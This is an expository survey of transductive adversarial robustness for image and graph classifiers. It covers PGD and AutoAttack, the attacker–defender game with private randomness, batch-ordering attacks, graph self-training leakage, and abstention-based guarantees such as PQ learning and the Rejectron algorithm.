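# Transductive adversarial robustness: can a defender gain by learning from the attacked inputs?

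## Fixed classifiers, adversarial inputs and learning from the test batch

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "horse" or "truck". Developers usually train a model on labeled examples, then freeze its parameters and run the frozen model, called a static model, on new inputs. The field of adversarial robustness studies how well a classifier performs when someone chooses the inputs to make it fail.

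A transductive defender instead collects the inputs that need an answer (the test batch), updates the model on them without labels, and only then answers. An attacker may have prepared some of those inputs, so it isn't obvious that learning from them should help. The case for doing so starts from how attacks on static models work and how badly those models still do against them.

### Attacks on a static model

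*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, an adversarial example for x is any valid input z that the classifier assigns to a different class and that satisfies d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε is the attacker's budget. The inputs within this budget form the perturbation set of x, which contains the altered versions that the attacker may submit. The definition assumes that every input in this set has the same true class as x.

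Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, frog and truck, and give the attacker a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8. A person will usually see the same picture with some faint noise. The leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under attack, is 0%.

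The standard way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct class y. The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attacker moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attacker needs a copy of the model to compute the gradients.

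Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the same procedure into a defense. Adversarial training looks for parameters that minimize the loss on the worst input in each perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, the developer runs PGD against the current model at every training step and updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. As Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, an attack that misses the worst perturbation gives only an upper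 bound on the true robust accuracy.

Plain PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein attributed this partly to its fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack stalls, though the model may be no more robust than a less confident one. For one published CIFAR-10 model, dividing the outputs by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, was enough to restart the attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35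 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 of the models. They offered it as a minimal test for new defenses, but it was designed for fixed models, so a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a model that changes at test time is robust.

### How robust static models are now

RobustBench excludes models that run an optimization while answering, so it is a reasonable record of what static models can do. Its top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues produced this model for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by adversarially training a large network on 300 million synthetic images. Adding a component called MeanSparse to that network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack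 to 75.28%, but accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack adjusted to the component.

The record has stood for a while. The newest of the 98 robust models in this category that Bunzel (2026) examined in *VanillaBench* dated from 2024. Smaller networks remain far behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast method. Among older results, RobustBench puts the model of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% and the best entry from March 2021 at 66.56%. A defense that reached 70% would have beaten every static model on that list in 2021, but would not today.

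Robust accuracy probably cannot rise from 73.71% all the way to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to models of many sizes and predicted that it levels off near 90%. In a small study, they found that people also classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their labels. One example is a photograph of a horse that people no longer recognize as a horse after the attack. So the assumption that the true class never changes within the budget fails for some images even at 8/255. They estimate that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, which is one reason to look for a different kind of defense.

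### Induction, transduction and semi-supervised learning

A static model comes from inductive learning, in which the learner uses examples to infer a rule for every possible input. In transductive learning, the learner receives the test inputs along with the training data and has to label only those test inputs. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who developed transductive learning with colleagues in the 1970s, thought it wasteful to infer a general rule when only certain inputs need answers. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) states his principle as a warning against solving a harder problem as a step toward solving an easier one.

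Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabeled inputs, and people easily confuse the two. The difference lies in what counts as success.

| Setting | What the learner receives | Where its errors count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive | Labeled training data | Future inputs |
| Semi-supervised | Labeled data and some unlabeled inputs | Future inputs from the same distribution |
| Transductive | Labeled data and the test inputs, without labels | Those same test inputs |

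*A Discussion of Semi-Supervised Learning and Transduction*, a dialogue at the end of the same book, uses a handwritten zip code to show why unlabeled test inputs can help. One person wrote all the digits, so a program that reads them together can learn that person's handwriting, while a program that reads them one at a time can't. The speakers never agree on a definition of transduction. One calls an algorithm transductive if its solution depends on the test points, and another insists that a transductive algorithm must make no predictions for other points. Work on defenses uses the first, looser definition. The defender typically trains a model using the test batch and then classifies that batch, though the model could classify any input.

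Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien also noted that if a transductive method beats an inductive one, the gain might come from solving an easier problem or simply from having more data. They saw ample evidence for the second explanation but knew of none that singled out the first. They warned that unlabeled data can make predictions worse when its distribution misleads the learner, which is a serious worry when an attacker supplies the inputs.

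### The same ideas on a line

Theorems about transductive defenses rely on a few notions from learning theory that are easiest to see with intervals. One is the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. An interval [a, b] on the real line can serve as a classifier that labels points inside it 1 and points outside it 0. Given any two distinct points, some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each point some interval contains it alone. Intervals can't label three points in every possible way, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

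Suppose the true rule is [2, 5] and the training data are the points 1 and 7 with label 0, and 2.5 and 4 with label 1. An empirical risk minimizer (ERM) returns a classifier with the fewest errors on the labeled data. It might return [2.5, 4] or [1.5, 6.5], since both make no errors. An error-free interval must exist because the true rule is itself an interval. Theorists call this the realizable case.

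The ambiguity between 4 and 7 does little harm when test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. If many inputs fell in that gap, a large training set would have contained some of them. For VC dimension d and n training examples, the error shrinks roughly like d/n. But an attacker who can choose test inputs freely will put all of them at 6, and a learner that chose [1.5, 6.5] will get every one wrong. The learner can't detect this from the labeled data, but it can from the test batch, because a cluster of inputs at 6, where the training data had none, is visible without labels. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) used this observation in *Beyond Perturbations* to build a defense that declines to answer in such regions. They point out that without unlabeled test inputs, even intervals are impossible to learn when the test distribution is arbitrary.

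### Goodfellow's moving target

A year earlier, *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) had presented an argument against static models in general that centred on repeated mistakes. The attack it describes needs no gradients. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then keeps resubmitting that image. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 images on average. In a run of 10,000 submissions, the attacker can then repeat the mistake about 9,950 times, which brings the total error rate to about 99.5%. To keep the total error rate down to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand.

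Adversarial training doesn't help against this attack, since it doesn't reduce errors on ordinary images and often adds some. Drawing the model's answer from a fixed distribution doesn't help much either. The attacker looks for an input on which the correct class isn't the most probable one, and the model gets that input wrong more than half the time. Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and proposed dynamic models, which keep changing after deployment.

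Goodfellow gave a deliberately crude example, a classifier that memorizes every input and abstains when it sees that input again. This stops an attacker from repeating one successful input, but it also refuses a legitimate email sent to two people. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can easily get around it by finding 10,000 different mistakes offline and submitting each once, for an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hoped for updates so unpredictable that an attacker who knew the whole model at one moment would soon lose track of it. He also recognized that updates are risky. Developers freeze models because they can test a frozen model, whereas a training update can ruin a good one. He was concerned with correlated inputs over time and didn't specifically propose learning from a batch, but later work on transductive defenses took up the idea of a model that the attacker can't study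 in advance.

Against a static model, the attacker moves last and can run PGD on the same parameters that will classify the inputs. A transductive defense changes this order, because the attacker has to submit the batch before the final model exists.

An old experiment gives some sense of how much a defender could gain by withholding the model's exact parameters. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to attack their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy without any attack. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself. They also tried transfer attacks, which are computed on one model and used against another. Accuracy was 64.2% when the other model was trained independently in the same way, and 86.0% when it was a network of the same architecture trained only on unaltered images. Withholding the exact parameters therefore raised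 accuracy by 14 points even against an attacker who had a network trained the same way, and no model had learned anything from the test images. A transductive defense could produce a gain of the same size just because the attacker lacks the final model's parameters. An attacker who knows the adaptation rule, the algorithm that turns training data and test batch into the final model, can also simulate the adaptation beforehand, except for any random choices the defender keeps secret.

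### Learning from inputs versus cleaning them

Many defenses act at test time without learning a new model. Croce and colleagues distinguish input purification, which alters each input before a static model classifies it, from model adaptation, which alters the model's parameters or internal state. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) purifies each image by rebuilding it from a compressed representation, then passes the result to an existing classifier.

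*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) doesn't count such cleaning schemes as transductive learning, because the classifier behind the cleaning step stays fixed. The attacker can treat the cleaner and classifier as one larger static model. Attackers broke most of the early proposals by replacing the cleaning step with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. Retraining on a batch is much harder to approximate in this way. The distinction isn't entirely firm, though, because an adaptation rule with no randomness is also a fixed function, except that its input is a whole batch instead of one image.

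### When the defender has a batch

All of this assumes that the defender can wait for the test batch. Chen and colleagues point to machine learning pipelines that already predict in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues add cases where an immediate answer is necessary but a later correction is still useful. A platform may have to accept or block an image at once, but it can run a detector over the day's uploads in the evening, flag suspicious ones for inspection and take some down. A hospital that finds a cluster of unusual lung scans weeks afterwards may still learn that a new disease has arrived.

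A face recognition system at the gate of a secure building can't wait to collect a batch of inputs, because the guard needs an answer while the person is standing there. A car must also react immediately to what its camera shows. Such systems can adapt to a single input, or to inputs they have already answered, but they can't compare the day's inputs with each other before responding to the first. Even where a batch exists, the attacker's share of it varies. Croce and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls a single image as well as one who controls them all.

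## The order of moves and what the attacker knows

Waiting for the test batch can help a defender in two ways. The attacker has to act before the final model exists, and the defender may be able to work out from the batch what the attacker did. Separating these two effects requires specifying when each side moves and what it knows. Chen and colleagues did this by describing the contest as a game.

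### The one-round game

The game starts with two independent draws from the same distribution, a labeled training set D and a labeled test batch V. The defender brings a training algorithm, which turns D into a base model F, and an adaptation rule Γ, which turns F, D and a received batch into the final model. One round goes as follows:

1. The defender trains F on D.
2. The attacker receives V with its correct labels. The attacker also knows D, F and Γ.
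3. The attacker replaces each input in V with a member of its perturbation set and leaves the labels alone. The result is V′, and U′ is the same batch without the labels.
4. The defender receives U′, computes the model Γ(F, D, U′) and classifies U′ with it.
5. A referee who has the labels counts the errors.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, set out the same game and stressed that the score concerns this batch only. Another batch would lead to another model and perhaps another accuracy. The attacker wants to solve

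$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} L_a\big(\Gamma(F, D, U'),\, V'\big),$$

where N(V) contains every allowed alteration of the batch and L_a is the attacker's gain, for instance the share of errors. U′ enters twice, once as the inputs that the model must classify and once as data that shape the model. Against a static model, the attacker can improve an image step by step while the target stays put. Here every change to the batch also changes the target.

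The definition includes other settings as special cases. If Γ ignores the batch and returns F, the game becomes an ordinary attack on a static model. If the attacker may alter inputs without limit and the referee counts wrong answers and rejected clean inputs separately, the game becomes the one with abstention that Goldwasser and colleagues studied.

The defender produces the model last but commits to Γ first. Wang, Ju and colleagues argued in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) that a defense that updates during testing has the "last move advantage". Their method, DENT, adjusts a small part of the network on each batch to make its predictions more confident. An attacker who computes a gradient on the current model therefore has a stale gradient, because DENT will change the model before classifying the attacked batch. But DENT's update is fully determined by the inputs, the model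 and earlier updates, and DENT resets the model after every batch. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore run the update on a candidate batch and obtain the model that would classify it. Finding the next improvement to the batch may still be hard, but the attacker doesn't have to work from an outdated model.

Announcing Γ in advance hurts the defender only if the rule responds badly to some batch, because the attacker can then search for it. By the max-min inequality, a player who chooses freely after seeing the other's move never does worse than they would by choosing first. But the defender here sees only part of the attacker's move, because U′ comes without the labels or the original inputs.

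### Private randomness and three kinds of anticipation

Many adaptation rules involve random choices, such as the starting weights of a network that the defender retrains. The defender makes these choices after the attacker has moved, so Chen and colleagues treat them as private randomness. The attacker knows how the defender will draw the random numbers but not their values. Croce and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who knows the test-time procedure and the parameters of every network involved, but not the state of the random number generator. If a defense also uses a collection of outside images, the attacker may have that collection or may have to guess what kind of images it contains.

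To say that an attacker "anticipates" the adapted model can mean three different things.

The attacker can compute the adapted model exactly whenever Γ is deterministic. This may be slow, because the attacker has to run the whole adaptation for each candidate batch, and some of the defenses that Croce and colleagues examined took several hundred times as long to answer as the underlying static model.

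With private randomness, the attacker can still predict the distribution of models. The attacker runs Γ many times with random numbers of their own and gets a sample of models that the defender might end up with. The sensible goal is then a high average loss over the defender's possible draws r:

$$\max_{V' \in N(V)} \; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[L_a\big(\Gamma(F, D, U'; r),\, V'\big)\Big].$$

A batch that defeats one sampled model may do nothing to the one the defender actually draws.

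The attacker wants a batch that fools whatever model results, which is different from predicting that model. Even exact knowledge of the final model doesn't help if the model gets every allowed input right. An attacker who knows very little about the model can still succeed, because different models often fail on the same inputs. The attacks that Mądry and colleagues transferred from an independently trained network succeeded in this way.

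### Two models and two perturbations

A small game shows how these things come apart. Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a horse in two ways, a and b, and has to pick one. Model A gets the photograph wrong under a and right under b. Model B gets it right under a and wrong under b. The attacker's best success rate depends on how the defender chooses between the models:

| How the defender chooses | Attacker's best success rate |
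| --- | --- |
| Always A, and the attacker knows it | 100% |
| By a secret toss of a fair coin | 50% |
| After seeing which perturbation the attacker used | 0% |
| After the attack, by a secret coin, because a and b look alike | 50% |

In the first case the attacker plays a and always succeeds. If the defender instead flips a coin that picks A with probability p, perturbation a succeeds with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. The attacker chooses the better of the two, so the defender does best with p = 1/2. The defender has learned nothing from the input, so the whole drop in the attacker's success rate from 100% to 50% comes from keeping the result of the coin flip secret.

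In the third case, the defender can publish the rule "B against a, A against b" and keep nothing secret. The attacker can compute the final model for either move and still loses every time. The defender's gain comes entirely from adapting to something it observed.

In the last row, the defender still moves late but no longer has the observation. It is back to tossing a coin and gains nothing by waiting. Without the coin it would do worse. If it always answered the ambiguous input with model A, an attacker who knew this would play a and win every time.

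The defender sees the altered picture but never the original, so it may not know how the attacker altered it. Suppose the same picture can come from a horse through alteration a or from a truck through alteration b, and that model A labels it "truck" and model B labels it "horse". Each model is then wrong in one of the two cases. If horses and trucks are equally common and the attacker turns all of them into this picture, no rule will classify it correctly more than half the time, no matter what the defender learns or keeps secret.

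In between, the defender may read the perturbation imperfectly. If the reading is right 80% of the time for either perturbation, a defender who trusts it loses 20% of the time. A batch can reduce these losses, at least against a careless attacker. Suppose the attacker applies the same perturbation to three images and the readings err independently. A majority vote among the readings is right 89.6% of the time, so the losses fall to about 10%. An attacker who knows the defender will do this can choose a or b independently for each image, and then one reading doesn't help the defender interpret the others. Some of the defender's gain from a batch therefore depends on the attacker repeating a perturbation, and a test with such an attacker will overstate that gain.

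### What a secret coin is worth

Game theorists know the coin-toss version of this game as matching pennies. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, used it to work out when choosing a model at random beats using the best single one. Their attacker knows everything except the outcome of the draw. For two models, let η_A and η_B be the shares of inputs that each gets wrong under its own worst attack. Let m be the share of inputs on which the attacker can defeat either model but can't defeat both with the same perturbation. If the defender picks A with probability p, their theorem gives the error under attack as

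$$p\,\eta_A + (1-p)\,\eta_B - \min(p, 1-p)\,m.$$

Plotted against p, this is two straight lines that meet at p = 1/2. Its lowest point must be at one of the ends or in the middle, so the defender should either choose between the models with a fair coin or always use the same one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) had reached the same conclusion in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, and found that the coin beats both models exactly when m is larger than the difference between η_A and η_B. If model A has an error of 50%, model B has 60% and m is 30%, the coin gives an error of 40%. If m is only 5%, the coin gives 52.5%, and the defender would do better to use model A openly.

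The case for random choice goes back to *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). The paper considers two-class tasks in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. It shows that no pair of fixed strategies is stable, because whoever moves second can gain by changing strategy. The attacker's best reply to a fixed classifier is to push inputs near its boundary over to the other side. This leaves hardly any inputs of the old class in the strip they came from, so the defender would now prefer to give that strip the other label. After that change, the old attack is no longer the best one.

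Pinot and colleagues also built a random mixture and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, against 42% for adversarial training. The 55% figure warrants caution because, as Dbouk and Shanbhag point out, the method produces one classifier that an attacker can defeat on every input. By their condition, the mixture helps only if m exceeds the other classifier's entire robust accuracy. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also say later work showed that this way of training mixtures is inadequate.

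With only two classes, the defender doesn't need the secret if a richer set of classifiers is available. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every random classifier with two classes, some deterministic one has an equal or lower error under attack. In the horse example, the defender could run both models and answer "horse" if either does. This is right under both a and b, since each perturbation fools only one model, but it misclassifies a truck whenever either model is fooled. The opposite rule, which answers "horse" only if both models do, is more robust on trucks but less robust on horses. The coin's error is the average of the errors of these two rules, so one of them must be at least as good as the coin.

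The proof doesn't extend to three or more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs discrete distributions on which random choice substantially lowers the best achievable error. It's unclear how closely photographs resemble these artificial distributions. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem is no reason to dismiss private randomness there.

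Researchers can measure how much a defense depends on its randomness by fixing the random seed and attacking it again. Croce and colleagues did this with a defense that nudges each image toward agreement with a second network before classifying it. Its robust accuracy was 58.4% with fresh randomness and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so the randomness added about two points. The static model without any defense scored 59.4%.

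Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, ran a similar comparison on DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Against a strong version of PGD, the original had 88% robust accuracy and a version that always used the same noise had 67%. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the original. Using three patterns keeps little secret, because an attacker could prepare for all of them at once. Much of the 21-point gap is therefore probably due to a weakness in the test, which used an attack that works poorly when the noise changes.

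Lucas and colleagues also showed that fresh randomness can hurt a defense. If a defense classifies an altered input correctly with probability p on each attempt, it classifies it correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. In the two-model game, where p = 1/2, an attacker who submits the same picture ten times has about one chance in a thousand of failing every time. Even at p = 0.99, the defender has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a hundred attempts. A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker. Private randomness therefore looks good if the defense is scored on its average error, but it is a weakness when the attacker needs only one success, such as getting a malicious file past a filter.

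### Several rounds

Most real systems classify one batch after another, so the definition needs more detail, such as what the defender carries over between batches. DENT starts each batch from the same base model, so an attacker can repeat the one-round attack. Runtime Masking and Cleansing (RMC), a defense from 2020, adapts to one input at a time. For each input, it finds the most similar examples (1,024 in the tests by Chen and colleagues) in a store of clean and attacked training images. It then trains the model further on those examples and keeps the updated model for the next input.

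For defenses that keep such a state, Chen and colleagues distinguish games in which the attacker sees it between rounds (state leaking) from those in which it stays hidden. In both, the attacker knows the original base model. Private randomness helps keep the state hidden, because without it an attacker who knew all earlier inputs could recompute the state. In a deployed system, the attacker may not know what other users have submitted, which hides the state a little more.

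Suppose the defender in the two-model game tosses the coin once and keeps the chosen model for 100 rounds. An attacker who learns nothing along the way wins 50 rounds on average, while one who sees the model after the first round wins 99.5, because only the first round is a guess. If the defender tosses the coin again every round, seeing the previous model doesn't help, and the average returns to 50. With a single toss, keeping the internal state secret may not be enough either, because an attacker who sees the defender's answers learns from the first one which model is in use.

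Seeing the defender's current state is also different from anticipating its next update. RMC's developers tested it with an attack that ran PGD on the model left over from the previous input. That attacker had access to the defender's state but did not try to predict how RMC would update on the next input, so Chen and colleagues classify the attack as non-adaptive. In their own experiments, the attacker knew the update rule and simulated it but never saw the defender's state, a restriction that favors the defender.

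The games also differ in who decides the order of the inputs. In what Chen and colleagues call the naturally ordered game, the attacker must pass on each batch as it arrives, and can alter the inputs but not choose which ones are in the batch. In the adversarially ordered game, the attacker can collect many inputs and choose which ones to put in the same batch. Earlier work had considered only the natural order, which is easier for the defender.

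To see why, suppose perturbation a works only on horses and b only on trucks, and the defender has to use one model for a whole batch. If a batch of horses arrives before a batch of trucks, the defender can recognize each perturbation, use B for the horses and A for the trucks, and make no mistakes. An attacker who can reorder the inputs will put equal numbers of horses and trucks in each batch. Whichever model the defender picks is then wrong on half of the inputs, even though the defender can see every perturbation. A defender who adapts separately to each input would avoid these errors.

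Against DENT, Chen and colleagues sorted up to 256 altered images by class before sending them, instead of mixing them, which pushed accuracy below that of the static models. The most harmful order depends on the defender's rule, so a test with one fixed order can miss it.

### A defender who has already seen the clean inputs

In Chen and colleagues' game, the defender receives only the altered batch. Research on graphs shows what happens when the defender has also seen the unaltered inputs. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using each node's own features and those of its neighbors. In the usual benchmarks, the developer has the whole graph during training but the labels of only some nodes, and the task is to label the rest. Graph researchers also call this setting transductive. The attacker adds or removes links after training.

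Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, pointed out that a defender in this position can be perfectly robust without learning anything about attacks. The defender stores the clean graph during training, then ignores any altered graph and returns the network's predictions on the stored copy. Accuracy is therefore the same with or without an attack. Gosch and colleagues proved that if the network has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, this method is an optimal solution to the problem that adversarial training tries to solve.

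The trick works because the defender sees the clean test inputs before the attacker alters them, and the defender answers after the attack. In the two-model game, the defender already has the original photograph and can ignore the altered one. Chen and colleagues' definition rules this out because the training set is drawn separately and only the attacker receives the clean batch.

Gosch and colleagues found that earlier work had accidentally done something similar to storing a copy of the clean graph. That work combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first network guesses labels for the unlabeled nodes and a second network trains on all the nodes with those guesses. The first network makes its guesses on the clean graph, so information about the clean test nodes reaches the final model. On the citation graph Cora, with an attacker who could change 10% of the links, self-training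 alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training without self-training sometimes made things worse.

The effect reached its limit with a more flexible network. Trained against an attacker who could change as many links as the graph contained, the network kept almost the same accuracy under severe attacks, because it had learned to ignore the links and reproduce the guessed label that went with each node's features.

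Keeping a clean copy is a good defense for a graph that never changes. But Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness matters mainly when the data also change for legitimate reasons, because an attacker can hide among those changes. A stored copy discards the legitimate changes along with the attack, and it contains no information about new nodes. Gosch and colleagues therefore moved their experiments to a setting where the test nodes are absent during training. Memorization is no longer optimal there, because the score is an average over nodes the defender hasn't seen.

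*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) takes the same precaution for an attack that searches for harmful link changes by trial, selection and recombination. It describes the results of adversarial training and self-training in the older setup as a "false sense of robustness". It trains on one part of the graph, validates on a larger part and tests on the whole. Even then, a defender that remembered the training links could undo any change between two training nodes, so the attack concentrates on links that touch the nodes under attack.

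## Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs when the learner may abstain

Perturbation sets leave out much of what attackers do in practice. For example, spammers may cover part of an explicit image with a large coloured rectangle to get it past a filter, a change anyone can see. Goldwasser and colleagues dropped the perturbation set and let the attacker replace any input in the test batch with any other input. In return, the learner may abstain on inputs it chooses after receiving the batch. They proved that such a learner can make few errors while rejecting few unaltered inputs, even if the attacker knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power.

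The setting has two classes, 0 and 1, and a true rule f that gives every possible input one correct label. The correct label for an altered input is the one f gives it, whatever the original was. If an attacker turns a photograph of a horse into one of a truck, the correct label is "truck".

### Why the learner has to abstain

Suppose every training example is the same input, with label 1. One rule labels everything 1, and another labels that input 1 and everything else 0. Both fit the training data. If the attacker submits only other inputs, a learner that must label every input will get at least half of them wrong under one of the two rules. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would seeing the test batch, because it doesn't include the labels.

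Real training sets are more varied, but the same problem arises for any input they give no information about. For example, a program that learned to recognize abnormal lungs from scans made before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 to learn from. Earlier theory usually avoided this problem by assuming that test inputs fall only where training inputs can also fall. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies abstention to machines that imitate an expert, a guarantee for arbitrary changes in the inputs requires either an assumption about their structure or a learner that can abstain.

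### Why it also has to see the batch

If a learner decides in advance where to abstain, using only the training data, an attacker who finds even one input that it answers incorrectly can fill the whole test batch with copies of that input, as in Goodfellow's example. Better training only increases the time the attacker needs to find such an input.

The learner would therefore have to make no errors on the inputs it answers. Rivest and Sloan studied this requirement in 1988, and Kivinen showed in 1990 that meeting it takes exponentially many examples even when learning rectangles from uniformly distributed inputs.

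Intervals show when abstention is enough and when it isn't. Take the earlier training data, with label 1 at 2.5 and 4 and label 0 at 1 and 7. The true interval contains everything between 2.5 and 4 and can't reach 1 or 7. Even without the batch, a learner can avoid all errors by rejecting everything between 1 and 2.5 and between 4 and 7.

Now suppose all the training examples have label 0. This happens when a developer wants to detect illegal images but has none to train on. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points, or beyond the outermost ones. Whichever label the learner predicts at a point x inside a gap, some possible interval makes that label wrong, and the attacker can make every test input equal to x. Without a batch, the learner's only safe choice is to reject everything except the training points, which means rejecting almost every legitimate input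 too.

With the batch, the learner can pick a number k, reject every test input in any gap that contains more than k of them, and answer 0 on the rest. The true interval can't contain a training point, so it lies inside a single gap. The learner either rejects every test input in that gap or answers 0 on at most k of them, so the attacker can cause at most k errors.

The learner also abstains on few legitimate inputs. In a batch of n inputs, fewer than n/k gaps can hold more than k of them, and legitimate inputs are probably rare in each of those gaps, since no training example fell there. The general proof has the same two parts.

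### Where errors and rejections count

The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers, and it rejects everything outside S. For inputs from a distribution D, the two rates are

$$\mathrm{rej}_D(S) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \notin S], \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h|_S) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

It's easy to bring either rate to zero by itself. As *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out, a learner that rejects everything makes no errors, and one that answers 0 everywhere rejects nothing. PQ learning asks for both rates to be low together. The learner receives n labeled examples from a distribution P and n unlabeled inputs from a distribution Q. For any P, any Q and any true rule f in the class, it must achieve

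$$\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Both the number of examples it needs and its running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The definition counts errors on the test distribution Q but rejections on the training distribution P. A user would rather have few rejections on Q as well, but nobody can promise that, because Q may consist entirely of inputs the learner has no way to label. What does hold is

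$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + |P - Q|_{TV},$$

where the last term is the total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn P into Q. When P and Q are the same, few rejections on P mean few on Q.

This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a program that learns which mushrooms are edible from 100 equally common species. The test inputs come from ten equally common species, nine known and one new. The distance between the two distributions is 0.91, so the bound allows the program to reject up to 91% of the test inputs even if it rejects nothing from P. But a program that accepts all 100 known species can reject at most the new one, which makes up 10% of the test inputs. A second inequality covers only the inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, and shows that rejections of these inputs make up at most Λ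 times rej_P of all test inputs. Each known species in the test is ten times as common as in training, so if the program rejects 0.5% of inputs from P, rejections of known species make up at most 5% of the test inputs.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule for learners that receive inputs one at a time instead of in a batch. An attacker inserts some of the inputs into a clean stream. Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones.

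### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

If the learner knew P and Q exactly, it could reject every input that is more than 1/ε times as common under Q as under P. These inputs have a total probability below ε under P. On the remaining inputs, errors are at most 1/ε times as frequent under Q as under P, so a classifier with error ε² on P would have error at most ε on Q.

The learner can't estimate the two distributions well enough for this. With fewer than about √N samples from a space of N possible inputs, it can't even tell whether P and Q are identical or have no inputs in common, because in both cases it will probably never see the same input twice. Telling them apart takes about a million samples when there are 10<sup>12</sup> possible inputs, and there are far more possible photographs than that.

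The algorithm Rejectron needs much less information. It only looks for differences between the training and test inputs that matter to some classifier in the class:

1. Train h on the labeled examples with an ERM.
2. Find a classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the batch, stop.
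4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

Since c fits the training data exactly as well as h, the learner can't tell from the labels which one to trust. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong. The learner abstains on these inputs if the batch contains many of them. If there are only a few, predicting with h can add only a few errors.

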